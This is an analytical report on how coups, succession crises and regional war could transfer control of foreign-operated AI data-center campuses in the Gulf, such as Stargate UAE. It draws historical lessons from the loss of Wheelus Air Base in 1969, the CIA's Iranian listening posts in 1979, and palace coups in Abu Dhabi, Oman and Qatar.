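# Regime Change, Succession Crises and Regional War as Triggers for Data-Center Seizure

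## Foreign-operated AI campuses in the Gulf and what it means for one to change hands

American technology companies are putting some of their largest overseas data centers in the Arab monarchies of the Gulf, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The monarchies offer cheap energy, land and state money, and the companies bring advanced chips and AI models. The result is often a foreign-operated AI campus, a large data-center site where a company from another country (the operator) runs the computing equipment. The operator may own the chips, or the building, or neither. The host state is the country where the campus is located.

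This arrangement works as long as the operator and the people in charge of the host state both want it to. A coup, a disputed succession, a war with Iran or a crisis between the United States and China could change who is in charge, or what they want. Such an event is a trigger if it makes a seizure possible or attractive. A seizure is any transfer of physical control over a campus without the operator's free consent, whoever takes it and whatever the legal form. This definition deliberately covers transfers by decree as well as by military force. It excludes a missile strike that wrecks a building, because nobody new controls the site afterwards.

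### The sites

The largest single site is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. It will cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by a senior royal, is building the campus, and several American companies will help operate it. The plan reserves the computing capacity for US hyperscalers (the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and other approved cloud providers. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the full campus's power draw at the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

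Only the first phase, Stargate UAE, is under construction. It should reach 1 gigawatt and is named after Stargate, an AI data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. G42 will build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the partners' joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Nvidia supplies the chips, in its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies networking and security. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as the first Stargate site outside the United States, and G42 (2025) has described it as a cluster it is building for OpenAI.

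On November 18, 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers from satellite images and company statements, still listed the Stargate UAE site as under construction, with no capacity running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first two buildings, 200 megawatts together, will start up in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The latest satellite image behind those dates is a year old, and the December date relies on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, which is more than a year late. No report of a start had appeared by early December. The other 4 gigawatts are further off, and after Iran's attacks on the UAE the authorities will probably spread them over several sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

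Other American companies may join the campus. In September 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were negotiating to become tenants, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

Amazon and Microsoft already operate ordinary cloud data centers in the region, which store files and run software for businesses and governments. Amazon has sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026, and The Straits Times reported in September that service was still disrupted. Microsoft sells its Azure cloud from data centers in the UAE and also owns part of G42, the leading Emirati AI company. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) recounts that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 had removed equipment made by the Chinese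 company Huawei.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its chief executive wants 6.6 gigawatts of capacity by 2034, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Humain received at least some advanced Nvidia chips in December 2025, and government services are reportedly using some of them. In September 2026 it was seeking a first $2.5 billion from investors and said that construction was on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). A data center that Humain runs for itself is not a foreign-operated campus, even if the chips are foreign. The AI facility that Humain and Amazon are developing near Riyadh would be foreign-operated if Amazon runs the machines.

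### Who holds what at Stargate UAE

Several parties can each control part of a data center, so a captor who seizes one part doesn't automatically get the others.

Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers developed the first fifth of the site, which suggests that Emirati entities own the building shell and probably the land. Ownership may matter less than physical access, because the host state's police and army control the road to the gate. US troops are stationed nearby at Al Dhafra Air Base, but that doesn't mean they guard the site.

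The 2025 plan was to power the campus with a mix of nuclear, solar and gas. The plants and cables are in the UAE, regardless of who signed the supply contracts, and a site this large cannot run for long on its own generators. The host state can therefore shut down the campus without entering it by cutting the power. The campus's dependence on water is harder to judge because Epoch AI lists the cooling method as unknown.

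It is unclear who owns the chips, which are the most valuable hardware on the campus. Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user, and says that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy chips for the site. The number of chips delivered so far is not public. If G42 does own the chips, the host state's national champion already has title to them, and any dispute would start between OpenAI and G42, its landlord.

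Administrator credentials are the accounts and cryptographic keys that let someone start jobs on the machines, read what is stored there and shut other people out. The operator normally holds them, so OpenAI and Oracle should hold them at Stargate UAE. That is an inference from the division of work in the joint release, and the contracts could split access more finely. American officials may also be able to monitor some G42 clusters. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional committee that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system, a "common operating picture". Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes Helberg as saying that it could assure American policymakers that nobody was improperly accessing clusters "used and owned by G42". That wording fits G42's own machines better than ones that OpenAI uses. By a meeting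 in late March, the State Department was describing the system as something G42 and its partners were still "exploring", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Even if it is built, a monitoring system would be of limited help to officials who needed to shut a cluster down.

The last item is the model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Anyone with a working copy and enough chips can run the model without its maker. OpenAI holds the weights of its own models, but a data center needs a copy on site while it runs a model for users. The weights a captor could get therefore depend on which models OpenAI loads in Abu Dhabi, how it encrypts them and where it keeps the keys.

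The lower layers are hard to move and easy to take by force, while the upper layers are easy to move and hard to take by force. An operator can revoke credentials from another continent in minutes, and can also delete weights if the connection holds. The captor would then have a powered hall full of locked machines, which would be worth less but still have value. Someone with physical possession, capable engineers and spare parts could in principle wipe the machines and load other software. The machines' value to the captor depends a good deal on the technical question of how hard that would be with current Nvidia systems.

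### The American export terms

US export law governs which advanced chips may enter the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The figure for the original partnership was far higher, at up to 500,000 chips a year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, and reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026.

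That month the department moved the UAE into a favored export category alongside longstanding American allies, under a rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Listed recipients there can now get advanced chips without a licence, and so without the security conditions attached to the earlier licences. The list consists of UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, point out that every end user has to be on the list, not only the buyer, and that Emirati state-owned corporations don't qualify as government agencies. The department made no such change for Saudi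 Arabia.

The list matters for seizure because the rule covers transfers inside the UAE as well as exports to it, and the approved government agencies include the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. Read literally, the rule would let chips pass from an American operator to the Emirati army without a US licence, unless one of the separate restrictions on end uses and end users applied. A new government would presumably keep that status until the Commerce Department withdrew it. The department's leverage is over future shipments, spare parts and support, because it cannot recall chips that are already installed.

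G42's permission expires on April 6, 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. Some summaries, including the one by Egan and colleagues, give April 10. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by the expiry date, they must apply again to keep their status. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. In September 2026 TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Creating a new US-based vehicle was another option, and there was no final decision on either. No sale had been reported by early December.

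A sale to American majority owners would change how a seizure looked. At present, an Emirati government that pressured G42 would be pressuring a company whose owners are largely on its own side, and foreigners might struggle to say exactly what they had lost. After a sale, the same act would look like taking American property. The sale would not make a seizure physically harder, because the soldiers, power lines and land would be where they were before.

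### Ways a campus can change hands

The most orderly way for a campus to change hands is for the sitting government to take it. The government might requisition the campus, which means taking it compulsorily for its own use in an emergency, normally with compensation. It might also nationalize the operator's share or order local staff to hand over their access. It already controls the area around the site, so it may not need to send anyone in, and an operator that wants to keep its other business in the country has reason to comply quietly. Outsiders could find it hard to distinguish such a seizure from a renegotiated contract.

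A new government can also inherit a campus. In a regime change, the whole ruling group is replaced, and its successors take over the ministries, the army and the state's shareholdings. The same guards may remain at the campus but answer to the new government. Whether this amounts to a seizure depends on what the new rulers do. If they let the operator keep running the machines on the old terms, control of the computing equipment has not changed hands. A palace coup, in which members of the ruling family replace the ruler but keep the monarchy, raises the same question in a milder form.

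Capture by a foreign army is different because the army may doubt it can hold the territory. It would then have a reason to strip the site and ship the chips home, where it has its own power supply and engineers. It would also have little interest in keeping the operator's goodwill.

In a civil conflict, different factions can end up controlling different layers. One armed group might hold the buildings while a rival holds the power plant or the port through which spare parts arrive. Either group could then stop the campus from running, so anyone operating it would need both to agree. The operator may have to pay both groups, or side with one and become the other's enemy.

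Finally, an operator may leave without being forced out, because its staff are in danger or its insurer has withdrawn, and somebody else may move in. This still counts as a seizure if the operator never agreed to the new occupant. This is how a bombing campaign with no ground troops could lead to a change of control. It also gives the operator the best chance to delete data and lock systems before leaving.

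### Two kinds of warning

How much an operator can save depends on how early it is warned. Strategic warning consists of signs that an event has become more likely, and it comes weeks to years ahead. In April 2026, for example, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the supposed site. Viewers had reason to think an attack was more likely, but they could not tell when it would happen. Tactical warning consists of signs that a particular event is about to happen, such as an embassy telling its staff to leave the country by the next morning, and it comes hours to days ahead.

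An operator with months of warning can decide never to store its best models at the site, keep the encryption keys abroad, or slow down chip deliveries. With only a day, it can fly people out, revoke credentials and delete weights, but it cannot dismantle and ship tens of thousands of chips, especially through an airport crowded with people trying to leave. Any decision to keep hardware from a captor therefore has to be made months ahead, on strategic warning, when the danger is still easy to dismiss.

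## Libya 1969 and Iran 1979: fallen monarchies and lost American installations

In September 1969 army officers overthrew King Idris of Libya, and they soon pressed the United States to leave Wheelus Air Base, near Tripoli. In early 1979 a revolution overthrew the shah of Iran, and the CIA lost two listening posts there. In both countries Americans were running costly equipment on land that a friendly monarch had let them use, much as American companies now do in the Gulf. The Americans had about nine months to leave Wheelus, but they lost the posts in Iran amid revolutionary disorder, and the staff there either left in haste or were taken captive.

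### Officers whom Washington did not know

Wheelus was the main training base for American fighter pilots stationed in Europe, who came to practice bombing and gunnery in Libya's clear weather. Its future depended on King Idris, who was about 80. Libyans had twice demanded the base's removal, and the king had reversed the demand each time, according to the State Department's *Possible Alternative Pressures on Present Libyan Regime* (November 1969), a White House options paper written after the coup.

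*Implications of the Libyan Coup*, a CIA memorandum of September 16, 1969, since published by the State Department, says most observers had thought a military takeover unlikely in the king's lifetime. The army had only 8,000 men and no tanks, the royalist police greatly outnumbered it, and hundreds of miles of desert separated the main cities. The plotters took power with some armored cars. They struck on September 1, while the king was in Turkey, and by evening the crown prince had apparently gone on the radio to give up his powers and urge support for the coup.

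American officials did not at first know who Libya's new rulers were. In a memorandum that evening, Harold Saunders of the National Security Council staff could name only one man connected with the coup, a former officer called Abu Shuwayrib, whom intelligence files described as pro-American. Abu Shuwayrib was still the only identified member of the ruling council in the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 2 September 1969* (1969). Two weeks later, CIA analysts still called the rulers' identity unclear. In December, the State Department's *Short-Term Prospects For Libya* (1969), a national intelligence estimate (a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies), put the council at about a dozen men, virtually all between 25 and 30. It described Colonel Muammar Qaddafi as "apparently" the most powerful.

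Holsey Handyside, then the embassy's political officer, recalled in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that a few young US Army officers were training the Libyan army's signals staff, and that two of them knew Qaddafi and his circle very well. Around August 29 or 30, two of the trainers were at a party with their Libyan counterparts when three or four of the Libyans left and did not return. The embassy did not have permission to question the trainers before the coup. Handyside was convinced that with access to them, it could have predicted the coup and identified the plotters.

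The embassy could more plausibly have identified the plotters than predicted the coup. Men leaving a party early would mean little to someone who didn't already suspect them, and even a correct reading would have given two or three days' warning. Handyside had befriended the teenage brother of a boat builder who worked below his apartment. Three weeks after the coup, the young man visited in uniform and explained that he was one of the new rulers.

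The danger to the base was much easier to see than the coup. After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Libyans stoned the US embassy and burned two vehicles from Wheelus, and parliament began calling for the foreign bases to go. The Air Force started spending less on maintaining Wheelus and looking for sites in other countries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Years of Wheelus* (2008). It had about 27 months of strategic warning that it might lose the base, though it had no idea who would take it. Even so, in November 1969 the White House paper still reported no fully satisfactory alternative for the training.

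### Nine months to leave Wheelus

By its second day in power the council had asked the Americans to reduce activity at the base. On October 30 the foreign minister handed Ambassador Joseph Palmer a note asking for talks on "urgent evacuation", as Palmer reported in the State Department's *Telegram 1134 From the Embassy Office in Benghazi* (1969). The base agreement ran until at least December 24, 1971, but according to TIME's *Libya*, Qaddafi threatened to take the American and British bases by force unless the two governments gave them up. Because of this threat, the American departure counts as a seizure, even though it was negotiated and ended with a military band playing both national anthems.

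The White House paper considered several ways to pressure Libya, including a freeze on Libyan reserves held in the United States, a show of force by the Sixth Fleet, and a troop landing at Wheelus. It recommended none of them, mainly because a confrontation would endanger American oil investments that would have cost $5 billion to replace. Saunders wrote in *Instructions on Wheelus Base* that the secretaries of state and defense had "in effect assumed that we are out of the base". If a company operates a data-center campus in the Gulf, its home government might similarly give up the campus to protect something it values more.

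Talks were due to open on December 15. The draft orders for Palmer, which Saunders passed on in *Negotiating Instructions on Wheelus Base*, show what a departing operator needs from its host. Palmer was to ask for looser customs checks, entry for temporary staff, freedom from harassment, and the return of both base gates to effective American control. The last request implies that the Americans no longer fully controlled the gates. He was also to reject any plan under which the troops left at once and Libya dealt with the equipment. If the Libyans asked to keep equipment, he was to reply that the Air Force needed important items elsewhere and, without time for a proper survey, would have to remove everything except the permanent structures. The Air Force had already begun withdrawing critical war reserves.

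The two sides agreed on a deadline of June 30, 1970, in little more than a week. David Newsom, the assistant secretary of state for African affairs, wrote in *Conclusion of Agreement Regarding Wheelus* that the Libyans bargained hard but the talks stayed cordial. Libya had its own reasons to avoid a rupture, since its air force flew from Wheelus and depended entirely on American logistics. The State Department's *Telegram 169 From the Embassy in Libya* reports that in January Palmer warned Qaddafi that waiting until the end of June to arrange new support would ground the Libyan aircraft, and that Qaddafi acknowledged he still needed American help.

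The United States handed over Wheelus Air Force Base to Libya on June 11, 1970, and the last 48 airmen flew to Germany. The State Department's *Wheelus Air Force Base Closure* gives the value of the property the United States removed and the property it left behind.

| Property | Value | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent structures | $43 million after depreciation ($77 million when new) | Went to Libya without compensation, as the base agreement provided |
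| Equipment | $21 million | The Air Force moved it to its other bases |
| Non-critical equipment | About $900,000 | Libya bought it |
| Aircraft fuel | $750,000 | Libya bought it |

The same memorandum describes Libya's cooperation as "full". But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Libyan negotiators wanted vehicles, equipment and removable buildings in exchange for continued cooperation, and the Air Force's official history calls many of their decisions irrational.

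About two-thirds of the property by value stayed in Libya, mostly because nobody could move it. At an AI campus, most of the value could probably be moved, because the chips are worth more than the halls that house them. An operator with nine peaceful months could then save most of its investment, provided it had the legal right to take the chips. That right is uncertain at Stargate UAE, where G42 may own them.

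The Air Force remained at Wheelus, a training base, for 29 weeks after it could no longer train there. In *Circular 175 Authority for Termination of Outstanding USG-Libyan Government Agreements*, a State Department official named Moore proposed a possible claim against Libya for denying the United States "effective use" of the base after November 19, 1969, 11 weeks after the coup. A new government in the Gulf could likewise let an operator remove its machines but forbid it to run them.

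Libya repeatedly denied that it would let foreigners control the former bases. It later invited Soviet forces to Wheelus, where they stationed troops and equipment. American aircraft bombed the base in 1986.

### The Tacksman listening posts

The CIA's two posts in northern Iran, code-named Tacksman, intercepted telemetry from Soviet missile and rocket tests. Telemetry is the stream of performance measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, and analysts can use it to work out much of what the missile can do. The data helped the United States check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limits on long-range missiles in the strategic arms limitation (SALT) agreements.

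The CIA set up the first post in the late 1950s at Behshahr, near the Caspian coast, on the grounds of a palace. It added the second in 1964 on a mountain near Kabkan, in the northeast. Kabkan was about 650 miles from the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam, now Baikonur, and much closer to it than other American stations were, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*. FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024) reprints 1979 newspaper reports on both posts. In the early 1970s, some 15 to 18 Americans worked at Kabkan alongside Iranian clerks, cooks, technicians and guards. A plane from Tehran brought supplies twice a week and took the data away.

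According to an Iranian general who stood trial after the revolution, the land at Behshahr was the shah's private property, and the CIA dealt with him over it without going through the air force. This made permission easy to get, but the permission depended on the shah staying in power.

The CIA was still adding equipment in Iran shortly before the monarchy fell. The Space Review reports that in the fall of 1977 contractors installed Lazy Cat, a telescope for detecting Soviet lasers aimed at satellites, under a new dome at Kabkan. Local handlers warned the contractors about political instability and told them that three American contractors had been murdered in Iran more than a year earlier. The article says the telescope never went into service, but it dates the revolution to January 1978, a year too early, so its account of the last months needs some caution.

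### Behshahr abandoned, Kabkan captured

CIA technicians abandoned Behshahr on January 31, 1979, eleven days before the shah's last government collapsed. Revolutionaries held the staff at Kabkan captive until their evacuation in late February. By March 2, the US government said all 22 technicians from the outpost had left Iran.

Two American correspondents visited Behshahr that May, and the Washington Post report that FAS reprints describes a hurried exit. The departing Americans had left clothes and other belongings in their houses. Six unused barrels for destroying documents stood beside the radar dome. An unnamed source said the top-secret cryptographic equipment had been "taken care of", but it was unclear whether any classified manuals remained. Evidence from Kabkan is thinner. An engineer from the company that built Lazy Cat heard a rumor that somebody had smashed its mirror with a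 hammer.

Most of the equipment at Behshahr was intact and still switched on. About 50 Iranian airmen kept the air conditioning running and the backup generators fueled. Their commander, a 23-year-old lieutenant with some American training, had orders to keep everything working until the two governments decided what to do with it. He said he alone knew the combination to the steel doors. He distrusted the gunmen from the local revolutionary committee who ran a checkpoint on the access road.

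Iran therefore held the building, the power supply and the hardware, but it probably did not have the codes or the people who knew how to run the post. A captured AI campus could be in a similar state. The machines at Behshahr kept running for at least three and a half months without producing any known intelligence for anyone. According to the Post, the governments had not begun to negotiate over the equipment by then.

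Iran has since used both sites. By 2004, Behshahr had dish antennas that do not appear in photographs from the early 1970s, and satellite images show new construction at Kabkan in 2024. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* judges that Iran probably uses its mountaintop site to intercept signals from American and other satellites. The government that replaced the shah also inherited his large stock of American-made weapons.

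The lost coverage was hard to replace because it depended on geography. The closure led to a major review of how well the United States could still monitor the arms limits, and officials considered flying U-2R and WB-57F reconnaissance aircraft instead. Listening stations that American and Chinese agencies set up together in western China later took over part of the work. Most computing is less tied to one place, so an operator with spare chips in another country could move a customer's work there within days.

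### Why analysts expected the shah to survive

In August 1978, less than six months before the CIA fled Behshahr, its analysts judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even "prerevolutionary" situation. Open Briefing's *Why the United States was caught off-guard on Iran* quotes the judgment as a classic case of strategic surprise. The intelligence agencies were also drafting a national estimate on Iran that year but abandoned it, so the government entered the shah's final months without an agreed written view of whether he would stay in power.

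The CIA then asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist working for it as a consultant, to find out what had gone wrong. In the spring of 1979, he was the main writer of a 186-page study, since declassified and posted by the National Security Archive (2019). It covers the summer of 1977 to November 1978, when, according to the study, it became clear that the shah's regime might not survive.

Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* reprints the study with comments by senior CIA officials. In Jervis's account, the central error concerned the shah's willingness to use force. Analysts believed that he was strong and decisive and would crack down if the protests seriously threatened him. When he did not crack down hard, they took his restraint as a sign that the threat was manageable. But a ruler who was losing his nerve would have shown the same restraint. Analysts had no way to tell the two cases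 apart, so almost nothing short of the shah's fall could have proved them wrong.

Jervis also found that analysts underrated how strongly religion could unite the opposition. According to a Shepherd Express review's summary of his book, few American officials spoke Persian well, and they tended to listen to Westernized Iranians who spoke English. More broadly, Jervis argues that people's expectations and needs strongly shaped what they saw in the evidence. Officials' reliance on the listening posts is a plausible example of such a need, since it gave them a reason to hope that the shah would stay.

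This explanation has the benefit of hindsight, and Jervis does not promise that reforming the agencies would prevent the next failure. But it does suggest that anyone who believes a Gulf ruler would act decisively in a crisis should write down beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

Signs of trouble were public throughout 1978. The table counts the time from each one to the evacuation of Behshahr.

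| Date | Sign | Time before January 31, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| January 9, 1978 | Police fire on religious protesters in the city of Qom | Nearly 13 months |
| May 8, 1978 | A cable from Tehran quotes the shah wondering whether so many protesters can all be crazy | Nearly 9 months |
| September 8, 1978 | Troops fire on a crowd in Tehran under martial law | Nearly 5 months |
| November 6, 1978 | The shah appoints a military government | Nearly 3 months |
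| January 16, 1979 | The shah leaves Iran | 15 days |

An operator who foresaw the revolution from the protests of January 1978 would have had about a year to leave, but many governments survive such protests. By September the shah had imposed martial law and his troops had killed demonstrators in the capital, yet the unrest continued. A careful operator could reasonably have started removing equipment then, with nearly five months left. The Air Force took about six months to clear Wheelus, a far larger site. But if the CIA had left early and the shah had survived, it would have needlessly given up its best view of Soviet missile tests and probably offended him.

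### Time before the fall and time after it

The United States had most of its usable time to withdraw after the change of power in Libya and before it in Iran. Although officials in Washington recognized no warning of the Libyan coup, the new rulers then allowed an orderly withdrawal. The Iranian revolution built up in public for a year, but once the state began to break down, the CIA had only days to act. For an operator, waiting for the outcome before moving anything would have worked well at Wheelus but badly at Behshahr.

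Part of the difference was that Libya's new rulers could keep their promises. The council seemed firmly in control within two days, so guards and customs officers honored an agreement made with it. In Iran at the end of January 1979, the old government was collapsing and nothing had yet replaced it. Even in May, airmen and committee gunmen who distrusted each other were guarding different parts of the same site.

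The Libyan officers also had reason to be patient. They needed revenue from oil fields that American companies ran, and they wanted American support for their aircraft. CIA analysts thought the officers probably feared intervention too, with about 5,000 Americans at Wheelus, 1,100 British troops near Tobruk and the Sixth Fleet not far away. A new Gulf government might similarly want more chips and technical help. A company's staff would not frighten it, so a great deal would depend on whether the new rulers thought nearby American forces might act on the company's behalf.

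## Palace coups in Abu Dhabi, Oman and Qatar, and what happened to foreign partners

Foreign oil and gas companies kept operating after the palace coups in Abu Dhabi in 1966, Oman in 1970 and Qatar in 1995. Those coups kept power in the ruling family, whereas the new rulers of Libya and Iran came from outside the royal family and had little reason to protect the old ruler's foreign partners. The three coups are somewhat reassuring for American companies in the Gulf. But Britain helped install the new rulers of Abu Dhabi and Oman, so those two cases can't show how foreign companies fare when a ruling family replaces its ruler without outside help.

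### Abu Dhabi, 1966

Abu Dhabi was then one of the Trucial States, seven small sheikhdoms that later formed the UAE. Britain controlled their defense and foreign policy by treaty. Abu Dhabi's ruler, Sheikh Shakhbut bin Sultan, received about £25 million a year from oil and spent very little of it. London greeted his removal with "unconcealed relief", according to *A Change Of Sheikhs* (1966), a commentary in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

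British officials had already removed Sheikh Saqr of Sharjah in 1965. *Persian Gulf coups misrepresented* (Bradshaw and Curtis, 2022) describes an unwritten policy of overthrowing rulers who broke their treaty commitments, failed to develop their states or refused advice. Saqr had grown close to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. He accepted an invitation to a meeting in Dubai. Terence Clark, later a British ambassador, says in BBC News' *Secret deals ending Britain's control in Gulf revealed* that the Trucial Oman Scouts, Britain's local military force, then disarmed Saqr's bodyguards, and a British official told Saqr that his family had decided to remove him. A cousin became ruler.

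In Abu Dhabi, the ruling family formally initiated the removal of Shakhbut. Helene von Bismarck's *British Policy in the Persian Gulf, 1961–1968* (2013) quotes a letter, received by the British political agency on the evening of August 4, 1966, in which the "Heads and lawful representatives" of the family asked for British help in removing him. According to The National's *British diplomat who backed Sheikh Zayed in 1966 dies*, the British diplomat Glencairn Balfour-Paul failed to persuade Shakhbut to go in long talks, but Shakhbut gave way soon afterwards. The Scouts formed a guard of honor as he stood down. Given what they had done to Saqr's bodyguards a year earlier, Shakhbut probably understood that they were also there to use force if he refused. By August 6 his younger brother Zayed had become ruler without bloodshed.

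British officials therefore had at least two days' notice. An oil company could have learned of the plan only from them or from the family. The public sign of trouble was Shakhbut's refusal to spend money, but this had gone on for years and could not be used to predict when a coup would happen.

The Abu Dhabi Petroleum Company, a consortium of Western oil companies, had signed a new concession with Shakhbut in 1965 that split profits equally between the ruler and the company, according to *Oil* (1965), a summary of a British government file by the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive (AGDA). The company kept its concession under Zayed, who began by changing how the state managed its money. He ordered about half of its reserves into a new government account, pressed the banks for a higher interest rate and met a Bank of England official about setting up an investment board, according to AGDA's *Financial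 situation* (1966). Britain also helped him build a navy, as *British naval assistance at the twilight of empire* describes.

### Oman, 1970

Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman lived in his palace at Salalah, in the southern province of Dhofar, where rebels held much of the surrounding area. When a second insurgency appeared in the north, the British government worried about fighting so close to Gulf oil facilities, according to Orient XXI's *Oman*. The foreigners who conspired against Said worked for him. British officers commanded his army, and his defense secretary, Colonel Hugh Oldman, was also British.

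Their chosen successor was Said's son Qaboos, who had trained as an officer at Sandhurst, the British military academy. AGDA's *Muscat and Oman* (1970) lists the British preparations, which included a communications blackout until the royal family had elected Qaboos and a procedure for London to recognize him. If the first attempt failed, the army, on Oldman's instructions, was to help Qaboos recover Salalah and depose his father. A BBC radio program later drew on secret documents that officials had released by mistake. Whitaker's *A very British coup* (2009) quotes a participant who told the BBC that the aim was to keep "the British hand concealed or at least deniable".

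The coup took place on July 23, 1970. Ray Kane, who commanded a company of the sultan's Desert Regiment, recounts in *Coup D’état Oman* that he had orders to storm the palace and take Sultan Said alive if possible. An Omani officer, Said Salem, went in with eleven soldiers. The sultan barricaded himself in a room and gave up when the soldiers threatened to burn him to death with a phosphorus grenade. By then he had four bullet wounds, according to Marriott (2020) in *The Sultan, the Imam and the Question of Oman*. He signed his abdication and flew to London. Four days after the coup, NZPA-Reuter's *Deposed Sultan In London Hospital* still called the details "vague and conflicting".

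By July 8, officials in London had a paper on the possibility of a coup, and a military brief a week later called Qaboos's bid for power "imminent". The British broadcaster ITV had also reported rumors of a palace coup in Oman on July 6, more than two weeks before the attack. An oil executive who saw that report would have had real warning that a coup was near, but no way to tell it from any other rumor.

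British officers kept commanding Oman's army after the coup, now for Qaboos, and with later help from Iranian troops defeated the Dhofar rebels. Shell and its partners continued to produce the country's oil.

### Qatar, 1995 and 1996

British officials had no say in who ruled Qatar after it became independent in 1971. Sheikh Khalifa bin Hamad seized power in 1972 while his cousin, the emir, was visiting Iran. On June 27, 1995, while Khalifa was in Geneva, his son Hamad, the crown prince, took over with the support of the ruling family. There were no reported casualties.

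Khalifa had given Hamad wide authority in 1992 and tried to take some of it back in early 1995, so anyone who followed the family closely had several months of strategic warning. There is no good public evidence that a foreign government took part or that foreign companies knew the date.

After the quick takeover, Khalifa called his son an "ignorant man" and insisted that he was still the legitimate ruler. Hamad hired an American law firm to freeze his father's bank accounts abroad, hoping to keep the money from funding a counter-coup. When two men claim to be emir, a foreign company that owes the state money has to decide whose instructions to follow. The loser may later sue the company, or the winner may punish it.

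The counter-coup plot came in February 1996. Its leader was Hamad bin Jassim bin Hamad, a cousin of the new emir and a former economy minister and police chief. (The later prime minister Hamad bin Jassim is a different man.) The plan was for armed men to hold the emir at his residence, but the authorities discovered it before it began. In 2000 a court gave the leader and 32 others life sentences.

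Qatar accuses Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt of backing the plot. Al Jazeera, which the Qatari state funds, presented the accusation in a 2018 documentary, when Qatar was in open dispute with all four. An Emirati minister called the documentary a fabrication. The charge has some independent support, because unnamed Western diplomats told *The New York Times* in 1997 that the plotters could not have acted without Saudi and Emirati knowledge. The confessions are weaker evidence because, according to Amnesty International, the authorities obtained many of them by torture.

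Mobil, the American oil company that later merged with Exxon, was then helping Qatar produce liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Mobil had joined the country's first LNG venture, Qatargas, and in 1993 it set up a second, RasGas, with the state oil company. Both projects went ahead under Hamad, and Qatargas shipped its first cargo about 18 months after the coup. Qatar became the world's largest LNG exporter during Hamad's 18-year rule, according to The Straits Times' *Qatar’s former leader Hamad bin Khalifa dies* (2026).

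Military ties grew as well. Khalifa had signed a defense agreement with the United States in 1992. Hamad built the large Al Udeid air base in the late 1990s. American forces began using it in 2001, and in 2003 the United States moved its regional air command center there from Saudi Arabia.

### Whether need explains the new rulers' loyalty

A common explanation for this continuity is that a ruler who has just overthrown a relative needs recognition and money, which foreign partners can supply. Oman fits this explanation best. *Securing Oman for Development* (Anglim, 2023) describes the country under Said as an international pariah with two small hospitals for about a million people. Qaboos also inherited a war that he could not fight without British officers.

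Qaboos's tie to Britain loosened as he grew richer, as we would expect if need had held him to it. According to *The Limits of the Sandhurst Connection* (2015), he recruited independent advisers from the start of his reign to limit British influence over his government. He became more assertive as oil wealth poured in from 1973.

Abu Dhabi fits the explanation less well, because Zayed had a large oil income and the reserves his brother had refused to spend, so he didn't need anyone else's money. He did need British support at first, but British companies got no lasting reward for it. By the end of 1969, a British official in Abu Dhabi reported that American, West German and Japanese salesmen were making serious inroads into what had been "an exclusively British preserve". In June 1972 Zayed told the British ambassador that he would buy French fighters and helicopters because Britain had nothing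 comparable. By 1978 another official called France "dominant" in supplying arms to Abu Dhabi. Smith (2024) draws on these reports in *An Empire of Influence* to argue that rival powers steadily eroded Britain's position after it withdrew its forces from the Gulf in 1971.

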